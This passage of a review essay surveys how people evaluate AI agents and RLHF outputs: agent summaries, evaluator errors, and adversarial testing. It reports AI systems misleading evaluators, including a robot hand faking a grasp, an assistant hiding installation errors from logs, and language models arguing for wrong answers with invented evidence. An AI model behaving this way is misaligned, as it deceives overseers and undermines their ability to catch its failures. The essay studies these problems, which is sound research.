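where t is a chosen threshold. The difference from HIGHLIGHTS matters when there are many actions. Suppose four actions have values of 10, 9, 9 and 0. HIGHLIGHTS gives the state an importance of 10, although only one action is bad. The average value is 7, so Huang and colleagues' measure is only 3. If the values are 10, 0, 0 and 0, HIGHLIGHTS still gives 10, but the other measure rises to 7.5, because almost any mistake would now be costly.

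Alternatively, a critical state is one where the robot's choice of action has low entropy. Huang and colleagues trained their robots to act as randomly as they could without giving up too much reward, so the robots should act decisively only where their choice matters.

The test of critical states used two simulated cars, one trained for 10,000 iterations and the other for 3,000. They crashed about equally often, the first once every 700 time steps and the second once every 640, but the second failed in some simple traffic situations that the first could handle. For each car, the algorithm took the 1,000 most critical of 10,000 recorded moments, sorted them into ten groups, and picked the most critical moment from each group.

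Sixty people saw either these ten states, ten random states or a one-minute drive. They then rated how likely they would be to take control in various situations. Only those who had seen critical states were significantly more likely to take control from the worse car. They also agreed significantly more with the better car's critical states than with the worse car's. Their other ratings, such as how much they trusted each car, also favored the better car, but not significantly.

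However, people who had seen critical states were less likely to take control from either car than people in the other groups. Seeing these states helped them tell the cars apart but also increased their trust in the car with known failures.

### Dangers that the agent doesn't recognize

HIGHLIGHTS and critical states both rely on the agent's own values or choices, so they can miss dangers that the agent doesn't recognize. Amir and Amir acknowledge that a weak agent may not recognize the states that people consider important.

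Suppose a hospital delivery robot hasn't learned that wet floors are slippery. It assigns a value of 8 to driving across a wet patch and 7 to going around it. The importance of this moment is the difference, 1, so the highlights leave it out. If the true values are −50 and 7, the real importance is 57, and people may need to see this moment more than any other.

More training won't always help, because action values are estimates of future reward. If the reward function doesn't penalize breaking vases, even a perfectly trained robot will value knocking one over about as highly as driving past it. The problem is worse if the reward comes from a reward model. If the model wrongly scores some harm as neutral, the harm barely affects the agent's action values. Highlights selected using those values are unlikely to include the harm, so evaluators can't correct the reward model.

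Two other kinds of mistake are easier to catch because they tend to appear in the selection. An agent may recognize that a situation is urgent but take the wrong action, or it may treat a harmless situation as urgent. Huang and colleagues tested how people react to each kind, using the video game Pong. They constructed five sets of critical states by hand, with at most one error per set, and divided 72 people into six groups. Five groups were each shown one of the sets, and the sixth was told only that the agent wins 95% of the time.

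| The agent's mistake | Does the selection show it? | Effect on people's stated trust |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the wrong action in an urgent situation | Yes | Large drop |
| Treats a harmless situation as urgent | Yes | No significant drop |
| Doesn't recognize an urgent situation | No | No significant drop |

Huang and colleagues hoped that people would notice when a state was missing and refuse to use the agent. People who saw sets with a missing or unnecessary state took control slightly more often, which is a weak sign that they noticed something. But Pong should be the easiest possible case, because it had only two critical situations to keep in mind, the ball coming from below and the ball coming from above. A passenger checking a self-driving car would have to notice that ten sensible clips include pedestrians on crosswalks but nobody crossing elsewhere.

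The size of the summary doesn't help either, because HIGHLIGHTS fills its five slots for every agent and the algorithm in the driving study always picked ten states. An agent that recognizes hardly any dangers therefore gets as long a summary as one that recognizes all of them. The worse car's ten states at least contained a clue, because they showed simpler traffic on average and included some harmless situations.

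The objection has limits. An agent that often met a danger in training has usually learned to give it a low value, so the worst omissions will tend to be dangers that were rare in training or are not reflected in the reward. A clip also shows what happens before and after the selected moment, so it can reveal a mistake by accident. These methods also helped people more than random clips did in every main comparison. They are useful for comparing agents and spotting wrong decisions, but a summary without visible mistakes is weak evidence that the agent is safe.

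### Selecting moments in other ways

One remedy is to compare two agents. In *I Don't Think So*, Amitai and Amir (2022) build summaries from the states in which two agents disagree about the best action. In their user studies, people were better at identifying the superior agent with these summaries than with HIGHLIGHTS. This approach would reveal the wet floor if the second robot had learned to avoid it. If neither had, both would drive across and the summary would still omit that moment. Gleave and Irving suspected a similar problem with their reward models.

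Other rules use how often the agent visits a state or how sure it is about what to do. The system in *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) can select frequent or rare situations and then keep a varied set of clips. Rarity doesn't depend on the agent's value estimates, so selecting rare situations can reveal a danger that the agent underrates. However, the researchers noticed that users sometimes couldn't tell which part of a clip to look at.

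*Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) notes that situations where an agent is indecisive could reveal its limitations. Looking for these is almost the opposite of looking for critical states, where the agent is decisive. The delivery robot values its two routes at 8 and 7, so it is close to indifferent, and a search for indecision might find the wet floor. But the search would also find every moment when the choice really doesn't matter, and most of those would waste the evaluator's time.

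People can also choose what to see. *ASQ-IT* (Amitai, Amir and Avni, 2025) lets users describe a situation with drop-down menus, then finds matching clips in a library of recorded behavior. For example, a user can ask for clips in which a car starts behind another car in lane 1 and ends in lane 4. The menus for the driving task allow 30,000 requests. In a test with 40 people with no special training, about 90% answered correctly on four of the six questions about what requests meant.

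Amitai and colleagues tested whether this helps people diagnose a fault by planting one in a simulated car. The car drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, and then it started trying to hit other cars. Eight graduate students searched for the trigger with ASQ-IT, while five watched up to 40 clips selected by HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. The students using ASQ-IT did better, and they used their requests to test and reject their own explanations.

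The evidence is preliminary because the study had only 13 participants, and their task was easier than finding an unknown danger. Before looking for the trigger, the students watched two videos of the fault and learned that the car was trying to cause collisions. In a separate task with a milder fault, they chose the trigger from a list of four. Someone checking a new agent would have no such hints and might never think to ask about lane 2. Even the right request would return nothing if the researchers had never recorded the car in that situation.

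## When evaluators approve behavior that only looks right

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the company's announcement of Christiano and colleagues' method, describes a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. The hand learned to hover between the ball and the camera instead, and evaluators approved because it appeared on video to be holding the ball. The team solved the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which made depth easier for people to judge.

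The clip would have passed most of the selection rules described so far, because it looks natural, its goal seems clear, and few people would press "can't tell".

### Mistakes that average out and mistakes that add up

Random mistakes slow learning, but they average out over enough independent answers. Mistakes about the false grasp don't, because most people who watch it from the same angle will make the same one.

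As with the quick grip that sometimes drops a plate, one wrong answer can do a lot of damage if the learner trusts it. Suppose the learner is considering two hypotheses: the evaluator wants the ball held, or the evaluator wants the hand in front of the ball. At first they are equally likely. The query compares a clumsy real grasp with a neat false one, and the learner expects the evaluator to pick the option they truly prefer 95% of the time. The evaluator wants the ball held but sees two successful grasps, and picks the neater one. The learner then updates its odds:

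new odds = old odds × P(answer if the wrong hypothesis is true) / P(answer if the right hypothesis is true)

This gives 1 × 0.95 / 0.05, or 19 to 1 in favor of the wrong hypothesis.

Trusting the evaluator less only slows this down. A learner that expects the evaluator to be right 60% of the time moves to odds of 1.5 to 1 after the first answer and about 3,300 to 1 after 20 such answers. The direction the odds move depends on whether people are wrong more than half the time about this kind of clip. An error rate of 30% gives about 40 more right answers than wrong ones in every 100, which moves the odds strongly toward the truth, while an error rate of 60% moves them strongly away from it.

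High overall accuracy can hide such errors. Suppose evaluators answer 1,000 queries, of which 50 include the false grasp, and they get all of those 50 wrong and everything else right. They are 95% accurate, but the reward model still learns to reward the false grasp. Training then makes false grasps, the one kind of clip the evaluators misjudge, more common.

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed some of the labels in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data to test how much damage wrong labels do. Reversing a random 10% lowered a small reward model's accuracy at predicting the preferred answer by only 0.9 percentage points. At 30%, reversing the labels on the clearest comparisons left the reward model largely intact, but reversing those on the closest comparisons nearly destroyed what it had learned.

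Consistent errors did the most harm in near-ties, which is a problem for algorithms that look for those comparisons. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, while real people would probably get some close comparisons right. The experiment shows how sensitive reward models are to concentrated errors, but provides little evidence about how often people make them.

Developers may not notice that corrupted labels have damaged a reward model. Wu used the corrupted reward models to pick the best of up to 64 answers. When half the labels had been reversed at random, a reward model trained on the original labels rated the picks no higher than randomly chosen answers. But the corrupted model's own scores for its picks kept rising as the number of answers to pick from grew.

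Asking evaluators to explain their choices is also a weak check. In another experiment, 50 people compared chatbot answers and then justified their choices. On some justification pages, Wu secretly presented the rejected answer as the chosen one. People failed to report the swap in 91% of 200 trials, and some praised the answer they had just rejected. Their original choices may still have been sound, since the swap came afterward.

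### Rewarding what the evaluator sees

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) worked out mathematically what RLHF learns when evaluators see only part of what happened. In their model, the AI system sees everything, while the evaluator sees only an observation, such as a video from one angle or a log file. The evaluator assigns a probability to each course of events that could have produced the observation, then judges the behavior by its average value, weighted by those probabilities.

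Let G be the true value of the behavior, and let G_obs be the value the evaluator assigns to it. The evaluator's choices follow the softmax formula, but with G_obs in place of the true reward. Given unlimited comparisons, the reward model therefore learns G_obs, and training favors behavior that looks good to the evaluator even when other behavior has a higher true value.

An evaluator can err in either direction:

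- overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)
- underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Lang and colleagues use these errors to define two ways training can go wrong. Both definitions compare the trained system with the best possible one.

- **Deceptive inflation:** The evaluator overestimates the trained system more, and it looks better than the best possible system.
- **Overjustification:** The evaluator underestimates the trained system less, but it performs worse than the best possible system.

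Training can produce deceptive inflation without any intention to deceive, by favoring behavior that gives people false beliefs. Overjustification is putting too much effort into looking good. The paper's example is a doctoral student who spends all of a weekly one-hour meeting with an advisor going over last week's work in detail, leaving no time to plan what to do next.

The main theorem is that at least one of these failures must occur whenever the behavior that looks best differs from the behavior that is best. It assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The proof starts from the fact that G_obs − G equals overestimation minus underestimation. Compared with the best possible system, the trained one looks better but is worse, so its average G_obs − G must be larger. That requires more overestimation, which is deceptive inflation, or less underestimation, which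 is overjustification.

The theorem doesn't show how large the loss is. It also assumes the evaluator doesn't know exactly how the system behaves. An ideal reasoner who did know would judge it correctly on average, even without seeing anything.

### Hiding an error message

In one of the paper's examples, an AI assistant installs software while the evaluator reads a log. Installing a graphics driver is worth 1. The assistant can then stop or try to install a second package, CUDA. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages so that a failed installation leaves no trace in the log. A hidden failure subtracts 6 instead of 5, because the evaluator dislikes having information withheld.

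If the log ends after the driver, the assistant may have stopped there, for a total of 1, or hidden a failure, for a total of −5. An evaluator who thinks these are equally likely will value the log at −2. An openly logged failure totals −4, so hiding the failure makes the result look 2 better when it is actually 1 worse.

The table shows the average value of each of the assistant's three options in two situations. "Suspicion" is the probability the evaluator assigns to a hidden failure when the log ends after the driver.

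| What the assistant does after the driver | True value (50% chance of success, 50% suspicion) | Apparent value | True value (10% chance of success, 90% suspicion) | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 | 1.0 | −4.4 |
| Installs CUDA and logs errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Installs CUDA and hides errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

When the evaluator's suspicion is 50%, hiding errors looks best, so RLHF teaches the assistant to hide them, a behavior called deceptive inflation. The incentive disappears only if the suspicion exceeds 5/6, or about 83%.

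When CUDA will probably fail to install, highly suspicious evaluators cause the opposite problem. The assistant should stop after installing the driver, but these evaluators suspect that a short log hides a failure. RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to attempt the CUDA installation openly to show that it isn't hiding anything, at an average loss of 3.5 compared with stopping. This is called overjustification, so telling evaluators to be more suspicious isn't a general solution.

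### Modeling what the evaluator believed

Lang and colleagues propose interpreting each answer according to what the evaluator believed had happened. If people approve a false grasp because they think the hand is holding the ball, the learner should treat their approval as approval of holding the ball.

The researchers tested the idea on four versions of their software examples, with a simulated evaluator whose beliefs the learner knew exactly. Ordinary RLHF did not find the best behavior in any of the four. The corrected method found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of these successes to luck. It failed in the situation on the left of the table, where the assistant still hid errors.

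The correction failed because different rewards can explain the same answers. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages. If the evaluator thinks the two cases are equally likely, their answers reveal only the average value, which is 11. Values of 9 for an ordinary success and 13 for one with error messages suppressed fit the answers just as well as 11 for both. A learner that infers 9 and 13 has an incentive to suppress error messages, even with a perfect model of the evaluator's beliefs.

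In practice, nobody can write down the probability that a person gives to every possible course of events. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore assumes that people think in terms of features, such as whether the ball is in the hand. A belief is a list of how strongly each feature seems to be present. This approach also covers evaluators who see everything but can't understand it, such as someone reading a proof that is too difficult for them.

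The learner can recover the value of each feature if the evaluator's beliefs vary enough to separate the features. But if an evaluator always believes that a closed hand is holding the ball, the learner can't tell from their answers whether they care about the ball or the closed hand.

Lang and Forré prove that the learner can use a broader model of the evaluator's beliefs instead of an exact one, as long as the broader model can represent every combination of values and answers that the exact one allows, and the answers still leave only one solution. They suggest building such a model from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, and the learner would still need a way to detect when the evaluator has been fooled.

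### Measuring approval and correctness

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing to real people. They compared the same language model before and after RLHF on two tasks for which they knew the correct answers.

The first task used QuALITY, a reading test with passages of about 5,000 tokens on average (a token is a word or part of a word). The model chose between two answers and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could check the passage. The second task used APPS, a collection of programming problems. Ten students with programming experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases.

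The evaluators judged both models' outputs on 250 questions per task. They didn't know which model had produced an output, never saw the same question twice, and earned more money for correct judgments.

For the reading task, the researchers trained one model with a reward model based on people's judgments of similar arguments, and another with a general reward model based on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. In a pilot study, people had checked each program with 2.4 simple tests on average, so the researchers rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

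| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before RLHF | After RLHF | All judgments that were wrong, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

The false positive rate (the share of wrong outputs that people approved) rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY with the task-specific reward model and by 18.3 points on APPS. The paper's abstract gives these increases as percentages, but the relative increases are about 59% and 62%. Wen and colleagues calculated the rates only on questions that both models got wrong, so the increase can't be due to a change in which questions the model failed.

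Approval rose by 6 to 14 points across all outputs, while correctness hardly changed. With the task-specific reward model, people judged the trained model's answers less accurately than chance.

Evaluators did worse after RLHF even though they tried at least as hard. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF. On programming, they spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests. Most individual evaluators got worse, including 90% of those who judged programs.

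The trained model's mistakes were harder to notice. Its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent and included more believable invented evidence, such as statistics. Its programs had fewer functions and more complicated logic, so people relied on tests instead of reading the code. One wrong program passed every test its evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests and was easier to identify as wrong.

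When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for true correctness instead, it gave more correct answers and misled people much less often when it was wrong. The problem therefore depended on the flawed rewards, and it matters how realistic those flaws were.

### The missing stories

Three researchers who planned to build on the study found serious problems in its code. During training, the code cut each story off after 482 tokens, roughly a tenth of the average length, so the model couldn't have determined the right answer to most questions. When the researchers reran the training, the model answered with the same letter about 98% of the time after RLHF.

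The reward models received only the question, the two answers and the model's argument, without the story, so they couldn't distinguish real quotations from invented ones. The model's best strategy was therefore to guess an answer and argue for it convincingly.

The critics repaired the version of the reading task that used the general reward model. They switched to a language model that could handle longer texts, gave both it and the reward model the full story, and had the language model reason before answering. Accuracy then rose from 49% to 72% over training, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. The reward also rose, so in this version higher rewards went with better answers.

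Removing the story text again made accuracy much lower. But accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose, so the new language model or the added reasoning must also have made a difference. The critics didn't test these two changes separately.

They also didn't repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether the remaining wrong answers became more convincing. Even if those answers did, people might approve fewer wrong answers overall because there are fewer of them. Suppose people approve 47% of wrong answers before training and 70% afterward, as in the original study. With the repaired model, the share of all answers that are wrong but approved would fall from 0.51 × 47% = 24% to 0.28 × 70% = 20%. In the original experiment, about half the answers were still wrong after training, so the same calculation gives 35%.

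The critique applies less strongly to the programming experiment. The experiment's code cut off about 30% of the problem descriptions and limited the length of the programs, but the critics would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. They didn't rerun the programming experiment or the one with the task-specific reward model, although that reward model also wasn't given the story.

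The original authors replied that the setup was realistic, because popular training software often cuts texts off and many companies can't afford to train on long ones. They had withheld the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long text. They accepted that what counts as unintended is debatable, but maintained that the experiment illustrates unintended deception.

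Many evaluators can't check everything, as the reply says, but a person who has the story and three minutes can look up a suspicious quotation, while a reward model without the story cannot. The paper also described its setup as standard practice without mentioning that the stories were cut short. This matters because later work treats the result as evidence about ordinary RLHF. For example, *The Policy Cliff* (2025) cites the result as a "compelling affirmative answer" to whether the problems its theory describes also arise when rewards come from human feedback.

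The experiment remains good evidence that training with a judge that can't check facts can produce answers that fool people who can check them, but it is weak evidence about how often this happens when both the model and the reward model have the information they need.

### Ratings before and after the outcome

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found a similar gap between approval and real value in *RLHS*, which used a different design. They trained a shopping assistant that could see the features of three products while the customer couldn't. One version learned from ratings given right after the conversation. The other learned from ratings given after the judge had also seen a simulation of what happened next, such as whether the product met the customer's needs.

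In a test, 200 people shopped for a product with a required feature and then rated the assistant. Those who bought a product found out whether it had the feature, and the rest received no new information. Everyone then rated the assistant again.

| Feedback used in training | First rating (out of 5) | Second rating | True value to the customer | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
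| After simulated outcomes | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The true value is −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable one at the lowest price. The first ratings were almost identical, so anyone looking only at those would have missed the difference. In one simplified example, the assistant trained on immediate feedback said two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

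This supports Lang and colleagues' theory in a setting where people's mistakes affected their choices. However, an AI model played the customers and gave the ratings used in training. The setup also made it easy for false claims to succeed, because customers could learn about the products only from the assistant. Many real evaluators can check at least some claims themselves.

### When explanations make errors harder to catch

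Several other recent studies found that explanations can make people trust AI answers too much. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave people an AI fact-checking assistant. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

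*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on safety-related tasks. With the kinds of AI assistance it tested, people corrected the AI's mistakes less often, even when their overall accuracy rose. An evaluator can become more accurate on average while missing more of the errors that an AI also misses, so average accuracy is the wrong measure if the goal is to find those errors.

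How people judge an answer may also depend on its form. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI-generated answers using the source document, selected passages from it or an AI explanation. When answers combined information into lists or summaries, people relied on them more if they were given AI explanations. People were also somewhat less accurate with explanations or selected passages than with the whole document. The researchers suggest that when checking is difficult, people may accept an answer to avoid the effort.

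People who find an answer difficult to check may judge it by its appearance instead. The evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. The workload may have contributed to this, since both the evaluators and the researchers who analyzed the results reported being overwhelmed by it.

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which explanations made people agree with AI answers whether or not the answers were correct. But in the fact-checking study *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations didn't increase over-reliance compared with no explanation. Participants' comments suggest that they often used the evidence to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading.

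Easy access to evidence may explain some of this disagreement. Each claim in that study came with two evidence passages, and 64% of participants opened both passages for every claim. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had three minutes to find the evidence in a long story. The studies differ in many other ways, so a direct test would have to vary the effort of checking while keeping the answers the same.

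### Polished answers

People approve many wrong answers when checking is difficult. Wen and colleagues' evaluators approved more than 40% of wrong answers on the reading task even before RLHF, so this finding doesn't depend on the disputed training setup. There is also good evidence that optimizing for the approval of a judge who can't see the relevant facts can make that approval a worse guide to quality.

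It is unclear how much standard RLHF makes wrong answers more convincing when the reward model is reasonably well informed. Researchers could find out by repeating the human study with the repaired reading task. They would need to report both the false positive rate and the share of all answers that are wrong and approved, since training can raise one while lowering the other.

Good training also makes correct answers clearer and better argued, so removing polished answers from the queries would discard many of the best ones. But keeping only queries that look natural and that evaluators answer confidently won't remove polished mistakes. On the reading task, people were more likely to approve wrong answers with 100% confidence after RLHF. To find these mistakes, researchers need to check some confident judgments against evidence that the original evaluator didn't have or didn't have time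 to use.

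## What ordinary behavior leaves out, and searching for failures on purpose

People approve some polished mistakes even when the mistakes are in front of them. Rare failures raise an earlier problem, because evaluators may never see them. Suppose a system fails once in every 100,000 episodes, at random. If evaluators watch 1,000 randomly chosen episodes, the chance that at least one shows a failure is

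1 − (1 − 1/100,000)^1,000 ≈ 1%

To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, they would have to watch about 300,000 episodes. The rule of thumb is to divide three by the failure rate. At ten seconds per episode, this would take one person about five months of full-time work. During that time, a product that handled a million requests a day would fail about ten times a day.

### The yield of a query

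The yield of a query is the chance that it leads an evaluator to catch a failure:

yield = P(the query shows a failure) × P(the evaluator recognizes it)

Rules that favor clear, natural-looking behavior make failures easier to recognize, but they don't make failures more common among the queries and may make them rarer. An adversarial search, which looks for failures on purpose, makes them far more common but may find ones that people struggle to recognize. The numbers in this table are made up to show how the two effects combine.

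| Source of queries | Queries that show a failure | Failures that evaluators recognize | Failures caught per million queries | Failures approved per million queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behavior | 1 in 100,000 | 90% | 9 | 1 |
| Adversarial search, clear failures | 1 in 50 | 80% | 16,000 | 4,000 |
| Adversarial search, confusing failures | 1 in 50 | 30% | 6,000 | 14,000 |

Even the confusing search catches over 600 times as many failures as ordinary sampling, which is very useful to a team looking for problems to investigate. But using the same answers as training data would do harm. Evaluators approve most of the confusing failures, so the reward model would learn to rate them highly, as it did with the false grasp.

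Ordinary sampling also makes real failures hard to find among the false alarms. If evaluators wrongly flag 1% of good behavior, a million ordinary queries produce about 10,000 false alarms and catch nine real failures. With the clear adversarial queries, evaluators raise 9,800 false alarms and catch 16,000 real failures.

### How training finds errors that sampling misses

A failure that occurs once in 100,000 episodes can still matter for training, because RLHF can make it common if the reward model mistakenly rates it highly.

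In *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) worked out when this can happen. They measure a reward model's error as its average distance from the true reward over the training data, divided by the reward's full range. They measure the resulting system by its regret, which is how far its true value falls short of the best possible system's, on a scale from 0 for the best system to 1 for the worst.

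Their negative result applies when some way of behaving has high regret and the actions it takes make up less than a fraction ε of the training data. In that case, there is a reward model with an average error below ε that rates this bad behavior as highly as any other.

The proof constructs such a reward model by copying the true reward everywhere except on the actions that the bad behavior takes, which get the maximum reward. The model is wrong on less than a fraction ε of the data, and never by more than the full range of the reward, so its average error as a share of that range is below ε. But the bad behavior receives the maximum reward at every step, so nothing can score higher. If the bad actions make up 1 in 200,000 of the data, a reward model with an average error below 0.001% of the range can still lead to the worst possible system. A check on 1,000 random examples would almost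 certainly miss the mistake.

If the data include every possible action in every situation, a small enough average error guarantees low regret. For example, if the rarest combination of situation and action makes up 1 in 100,000 of the data, an average error of one ten-millionth of the range means the error on that combination is at most 1% of the range. The guarantee is much less useful for language models, because there are so many possible answers that most would be almost absent from any realistic dataset.

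The negative result shows that a dangerous reward model can pass an accuracy test, but it doesn't show that training usually produces one. Fluri and colleagues also assume the training data is fixed, whereas Christiano and colleagues kept collecting comparisons as their system learned, which gives evaluators a chance to see behavior the reward model has started to favor. However, Fluri and colleagues prove that similar failures remain possible even when training penalizes departures from the original system, as RLHF for language models usually does.

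### Testing agents where they are likely to fail

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) compared random testing with adversarial search on two simulated tasks. In one, an agent drove a car and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, an agent kept a 21-joint humanoid standing and failed if it fell. After about 300,000 episodes of training, a typical humanoid agent fell only once in 110,000 episodes. A random test with a 95% chance of seeing a fall would have taken longer than the training.

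When failures are this rare, a search has almost no examples to learn from. Uesato and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on records from earlier in the agents' training, when the agents were weaker and failed more often. The network predicted the chance of failure for each starting position or track. The search drew a batch of ordinary starting conditions, ran the finished agent on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed.

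For the median agent, the expected number of episodes needed to find a failure fell from 1,000 to 5 on the driving task and from 110,000 to 33 on the humanoid task. Random testing of the humanoid took about 77 hours per failure. The search took six minutes, after 70 minutes of training the predictor.

The predictor learned from actual failures, so it could identify dangers that the agent underrated. Highlights based on the agent's own values would miss these dangers. Every starting condition came from the ordinary distribution, so all of these failures could happen in ordinary use.

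The search can also measure how common failures are, if testers correct for how they chose the episodes. Suppose 1% of starting positions are risky, and the agent falls in 1 in 1,000 episodes that start there but never in the others. Its overall failure rate is 1 in 100,000. Ten thousand random episodes include about 100 risky starts and will probably show no falls. If testers instead use risky starts in half of the 10,000 episodes, they will see about five falls. Risky starts are then 50 times as common as in ordinary use, so each fall counts as one fiftieth of a fall. The estimate is 5/50 divided by 10,000, or 1 in 100,000, which matches the true rate.

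With this kind of correction, called importance sampling, Uesato and colleagues could reliably estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three after 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also tried to find the most reliable of 50 humanoid agents. During random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the test couldn't rank those agents against each other. The agent chosen by adversarial testing was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

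The method assumes that weak agents and finished agents fail in related ways. If an agent fails in a way that no similar agent did during training, the predictor has no basis for predicting that failure. These experiments also had perfect failure recognition, because a program can detect whether a body has fallen or a car has hit a wall.

### People hunting for failures

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried adversarial search on a task that requires human judgment. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, they trained a classifier to keep injuries out of fiction. A language model proposed the next sentence of a story, and the classifier blocked the sentence if it seemed to introduce an injury. The team treated every injury that got through as a catastrophe, as practice for systems whose failures really would be catastrophic.

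Contractors then looked for injuries that the classifier would miss, first by hand and later with a tool that suggested changes to the text. GPT-3 also paraphrased the handwritten examples. After each round, the team added the new examples to the training data and trained a new classifier.

| Classifier | Time to find a failure by hand | Time with the tool | Injuries missed in an ordinary test |
|---|---|---|---|
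| Before adversarial training | 20 minutes | 13 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |
| After all three rounds | 44 minutes | 26 minutes | 2 of 2,447 |

After adversarial training, contractors took about twice as long to find a failure. The ordinary test, which covered 100,033 story snippets, showed no difference. The classifier had only two misses on that test before the training, so the test could hardly have detected an improvement. It was mainly useful for showing that adversarial training hadn't made the classifier noticeably worse on ordinary text.

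The misses were so rare partly because the team set a very strict threshold. The classifiers also blocked about a quarter of harmless snippets. This did little damage here because the language model could propose another sentence, but so many refusals would be unacceptable in many other tasks.

The remaining failures were less serious on average, and many were borderline. Contractors could submit an example only if they believed it contained an injury, but when contractors labeled the handwritten examples, they marked only 46% as injurious. The figure was 84% for the final test set, where contractors used the tool and two other people checked each example. In a sample of ten of the final classifier's failures, the worst only implied that a character's father had already died.

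When the researchers used the tool themselves, they found more direct injuries, partly because they searched differently. So if one group of people needs twice as long to find a failure, that doesn't mean there are half as many failures. Most examples that fooled the final classifier also fooled the earlier ones, so adversarial training had left most of these failures in place rather than created them.

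### Whether adversarial examples make good training data

A system trained on failures that people found on purpose can learn too much about one kind of failure. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this with a randomized experiment in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering*. They had 741 people write questions about short Wikipedia passages. Some wrote ordinary questions, while others tried to fool one of two language models, BERT or ELECTRA, and earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that succeeded.

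Models trained on adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial tests than models trained on ordinary questions, but usually did worse on 12 question-answering datasets from other sources. BERT scored significantly higher on nine of the 12 after training on ordinary questions than after training on questions written to fool it, and the gap was more than 10 percentage points on six of them. Mixing the adversarial questions with existing data narrowed the gap but gave no clear advantage over mixing in ordinary ones.

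The bonus probably encouraged people to find a type of question that fooled the model and keep using it. In equally large samples, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. Models usually did better when they trained on a random sample of everything the adversarial writers had produced, including questions that the model answered correctly, than when they trained only on the questions that fooled it.

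Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) argued in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit* that a single round was too short a test. In their task, a model read a paragraph and decided whether a statement followed from it. They collected statements from three groups of writers over 20 rounds. One group worked without a model, one tried to fool a model that never changed, and one tried to fool a model that was trained on the new statements after every round.

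To compare the results, experts wrote about 1,000 test statements without trying to fool any model. For the first four rounds, training on ordinary statements gave the best accuracy. By round 20, the model trained on statements from the third group made 26% fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary statements. Its accuracy was 84.4%, compared with 93.2% for people.

Retraining the model removes the reward for repeating the same trick. This may explain some of the improvement but not all of it, because statements written to fool a model that was never retrained were also better training data than ordinary statements by the end. Wallace and colleagues found that the adversarial statements were more complex and, when the model was retrained, more varied. They suggest that a small set of adversarial statements is hard to learn from, while a large set covers more of the task.

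Adversarial statements cost about twice as much to collect but were still better value in the long run. They were also slightly harder to judge. After other workers checked the labels, 63% of the statements from the third group were kept, compared with 70% of the ordinary ones.

The long-run advantage appeared on an expert test that covered the same ten paragraphs used in the experiment. On two datasets with other texts, all the models did about equally well. Kaushik and colleagues' finding that adversarial data can hurt doesn't hold in general, but neither study found that such data improves performance on ordinary material from other sources. Both studies used models that are very small by 2026 standards, so results may differ for larger models.

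### Images that mislead models and people

A search for a model's mistakes might also find mistakes that people make, and failures would then become harder for people to recognize as the search improved. Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, tested this with images altered to mislead ten vision models at once. Thirty-eight people saw each image for about 63 milliseconds and then saw flickering patterns. They pressed a button to choose between two labels, such as cat and dog.

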